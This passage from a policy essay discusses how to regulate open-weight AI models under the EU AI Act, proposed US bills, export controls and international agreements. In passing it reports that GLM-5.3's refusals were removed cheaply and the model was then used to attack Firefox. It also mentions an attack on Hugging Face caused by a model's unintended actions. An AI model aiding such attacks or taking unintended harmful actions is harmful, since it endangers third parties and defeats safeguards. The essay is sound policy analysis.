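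Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of good staged release, but it doesn't fit their own scheme well. The restrictions on a yellow model stop working once everyone has the weights, so full publication makes sense only if the model has become green, meaning that the risk is broadly acceptable even from versions with the safeguards removed. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply, and Epoch AI then used the published model to attack Firefox. One could still argue that the benefits to defenders make this acceptable, but the framework includes no number or test for deciding whether they do. A company that wants to publish can usually find a reason to call its model green, so an outside body should probably make that judgement for the most capable models.

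### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires developers to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, to follow copyright law, and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, don't have to provide most of the documentation. They can lose this exemption if the licence has commercial restrictions. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to get a separate agreement.

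The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token of text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token, so a model like it would cross the line at about 42 trillion tokens:

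6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (42 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

Such a model trained on 30 trillion tokens would fall below the threshold no matter how well it could hack. The European Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, and that power may matter more than the threshold for efficient models.

The Commission can also fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall is effective when the model is offered through an API, but once the weights are published, it mostly means removing the official download. The Act applies to people who alter a model only if they change it substantially, and the Commission suggests in its guidance a threshold of a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would normally not be subject to the Act's duties for developers, though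 ordinary criminal law still applies to any attack.

### American proposals and the voluntary system

The United States has no comparable statute. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers and the government work together before a new frontier model comes out, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI cited this arrangement when it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners that month. But the order against Anthropic came ten days after the arrangement began, which must have made other companies less willing to refuse government requests.

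*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three stronger bills that Congress is considering. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. That liability rule would fit an accident like the attack on Hugging Face better than a crime by someone with a downloaded copy.

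The power to block an open-weight release matters only if the regulator uses it before publication. Timing is therefore a serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Emergency orders would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months, so their developers could catch up with three successive generations of closed models before then.

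Licensing could also conflict with the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech and recommends that any licensing scheme include speech protections. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a sensible middle position, opposing a ban on open models but seeing no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks.

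### What export controls can still reach

Export controls let a government require a licence to send a product or technology abroad. They work badly on published weights because people in other countries can download them without anyone checking for a licence.

American officials recognised this in January 2025, when BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, wrote a rule for the weights of advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains, any closed model less powerful than the best open one, presumably because guarding it would achieve little. Each strong open release would have shrunk the set of models under control. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule.

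The June 2026 order against Anthropic went much further by treating access through an API as an export. Mayer Brown calls this novel because BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. The order restricted a model that its developer could still monitor and withdraw. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which no American order could recall.

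Controls "can still work", in the view of Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, but only at the right chokepoints. After publication, a government can still act on several things around the model:

- **Chips.** A November 2026 rule restricts sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Such rules can slow the training of the next model. They do little against a gang that needs one rented server for a few days.
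- **Companies.** The US can impose sanctions on a developer or put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to it. The Treasury secretary has said sanctions are "on the table", as Lawfare reports. But by mid-October the government had added no Chinese open-weight developer to the list over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.
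- **Hosts and buyers.** A government can regulate companies that rent out access to a model and forbid its own agencies to use it. This affects law-abiding users most, though a host that checks its customers could also turn away some careless criminals.

### When other countries publish

A country's law can bind only the developers within its jurisdiction. Suppose six developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each is 90% likely to hold it back. If they decide independently, the chance that all six hold back is only 53% (0.9⁶). If one country's law stops three of them from publishing, the chance rises to 73% (0.9³). That still leaves a 27% chance that at least one developer publishes, and attackers everywhere could then use the model. In practice the decisions also influence each other, because once one developer publishes, the rest have less reason to wait.

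The rule also has a drawback. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, since most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train their own. America would lose influence over the models other countries use, and might gain little safety. This is a strong argument against a broad ban, but a weaker one against a narrow rule for a few dangerous abilities, because universities and start-ups could still use open models that lack them.

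An international rule would have to cover China, where most of the leading open-weight developers are. Tse and colleagues note that China's national cybersecurity standards committee has already called for model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules and state which uses they prohibit. These are only recommendations, and a list of prohibited uses won't stop a criminal. But Z.ai's delay and its part in writing the framework show that at least one leading Chinese developer accepts that some models need more caution than others.

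Governments should find it easier to agree about biology than about hacking. They use hacking tools against each other, and a country may hope that its rivals will suffer most from a model good at building exploits, but no country could expect a pandemic to stay abroad. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to stop its own developers from publishing a model that could help start a pandemic, even if it doesn't trust the others to do the same.
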